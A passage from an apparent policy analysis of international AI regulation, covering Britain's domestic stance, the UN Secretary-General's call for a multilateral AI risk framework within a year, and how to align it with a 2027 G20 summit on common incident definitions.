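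Britain's domestic policy weakens its case. The government intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids conflicts with other countries' rules. But the Paris Call's firmest promise is to follow standards that national authorities set or recognise, and Britain can make that promise binding at home without anyone else's consent. A reluctant government may ask why it should accept duties that the host has not yet imposed on its own companies.

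### The UN framework and its deadline

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for the widest agreement on 23 November 2026, when he urged member states at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements.

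The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also wanted companies to be accountable, as they are in aviation and medicine, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he warned about AI-driven falsehoods and military targeting. These are real dangers, but a framework meant to settle all of them in a year will probably be worded too generally.

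Guterres wants a separate, binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and negotiators could also handle disinformation separately. The framework could then concentrate on evaluation, incident reports and help for countries without a testing institute. A minimum agreement on those subjects would be more useful than a long list of principles.

The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so the United States could not block one as it could a G20 communiqué. But verification depends on access to companies, many of which are American. In September Trump brought together leading AI executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A UN framework adopted against American opposition would lack access to most of the laboratories it was meant to oversee, despite having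 many supporters.

Governments without such laboratories will also want something in return. The Barbados summit's Bridgetown Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and urged support for keeping frontier models under human control. This combination of capacity-building and safety is the strongest case for a comprehensive UN text.

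Guterres's year ends on 23 November 2027, and the G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27–28 November, according to *媒體：2027年G20峰會主題將是制定人工智能全球標準* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik of a report in *The Economist*. Officials will therefore be negotiating both texts in the same months, soon after Geneva. If they work separately, the texts could define a serious incident differently, and a company could report under whichever definition is easier. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on one definition in Geneva and using it in both texts.
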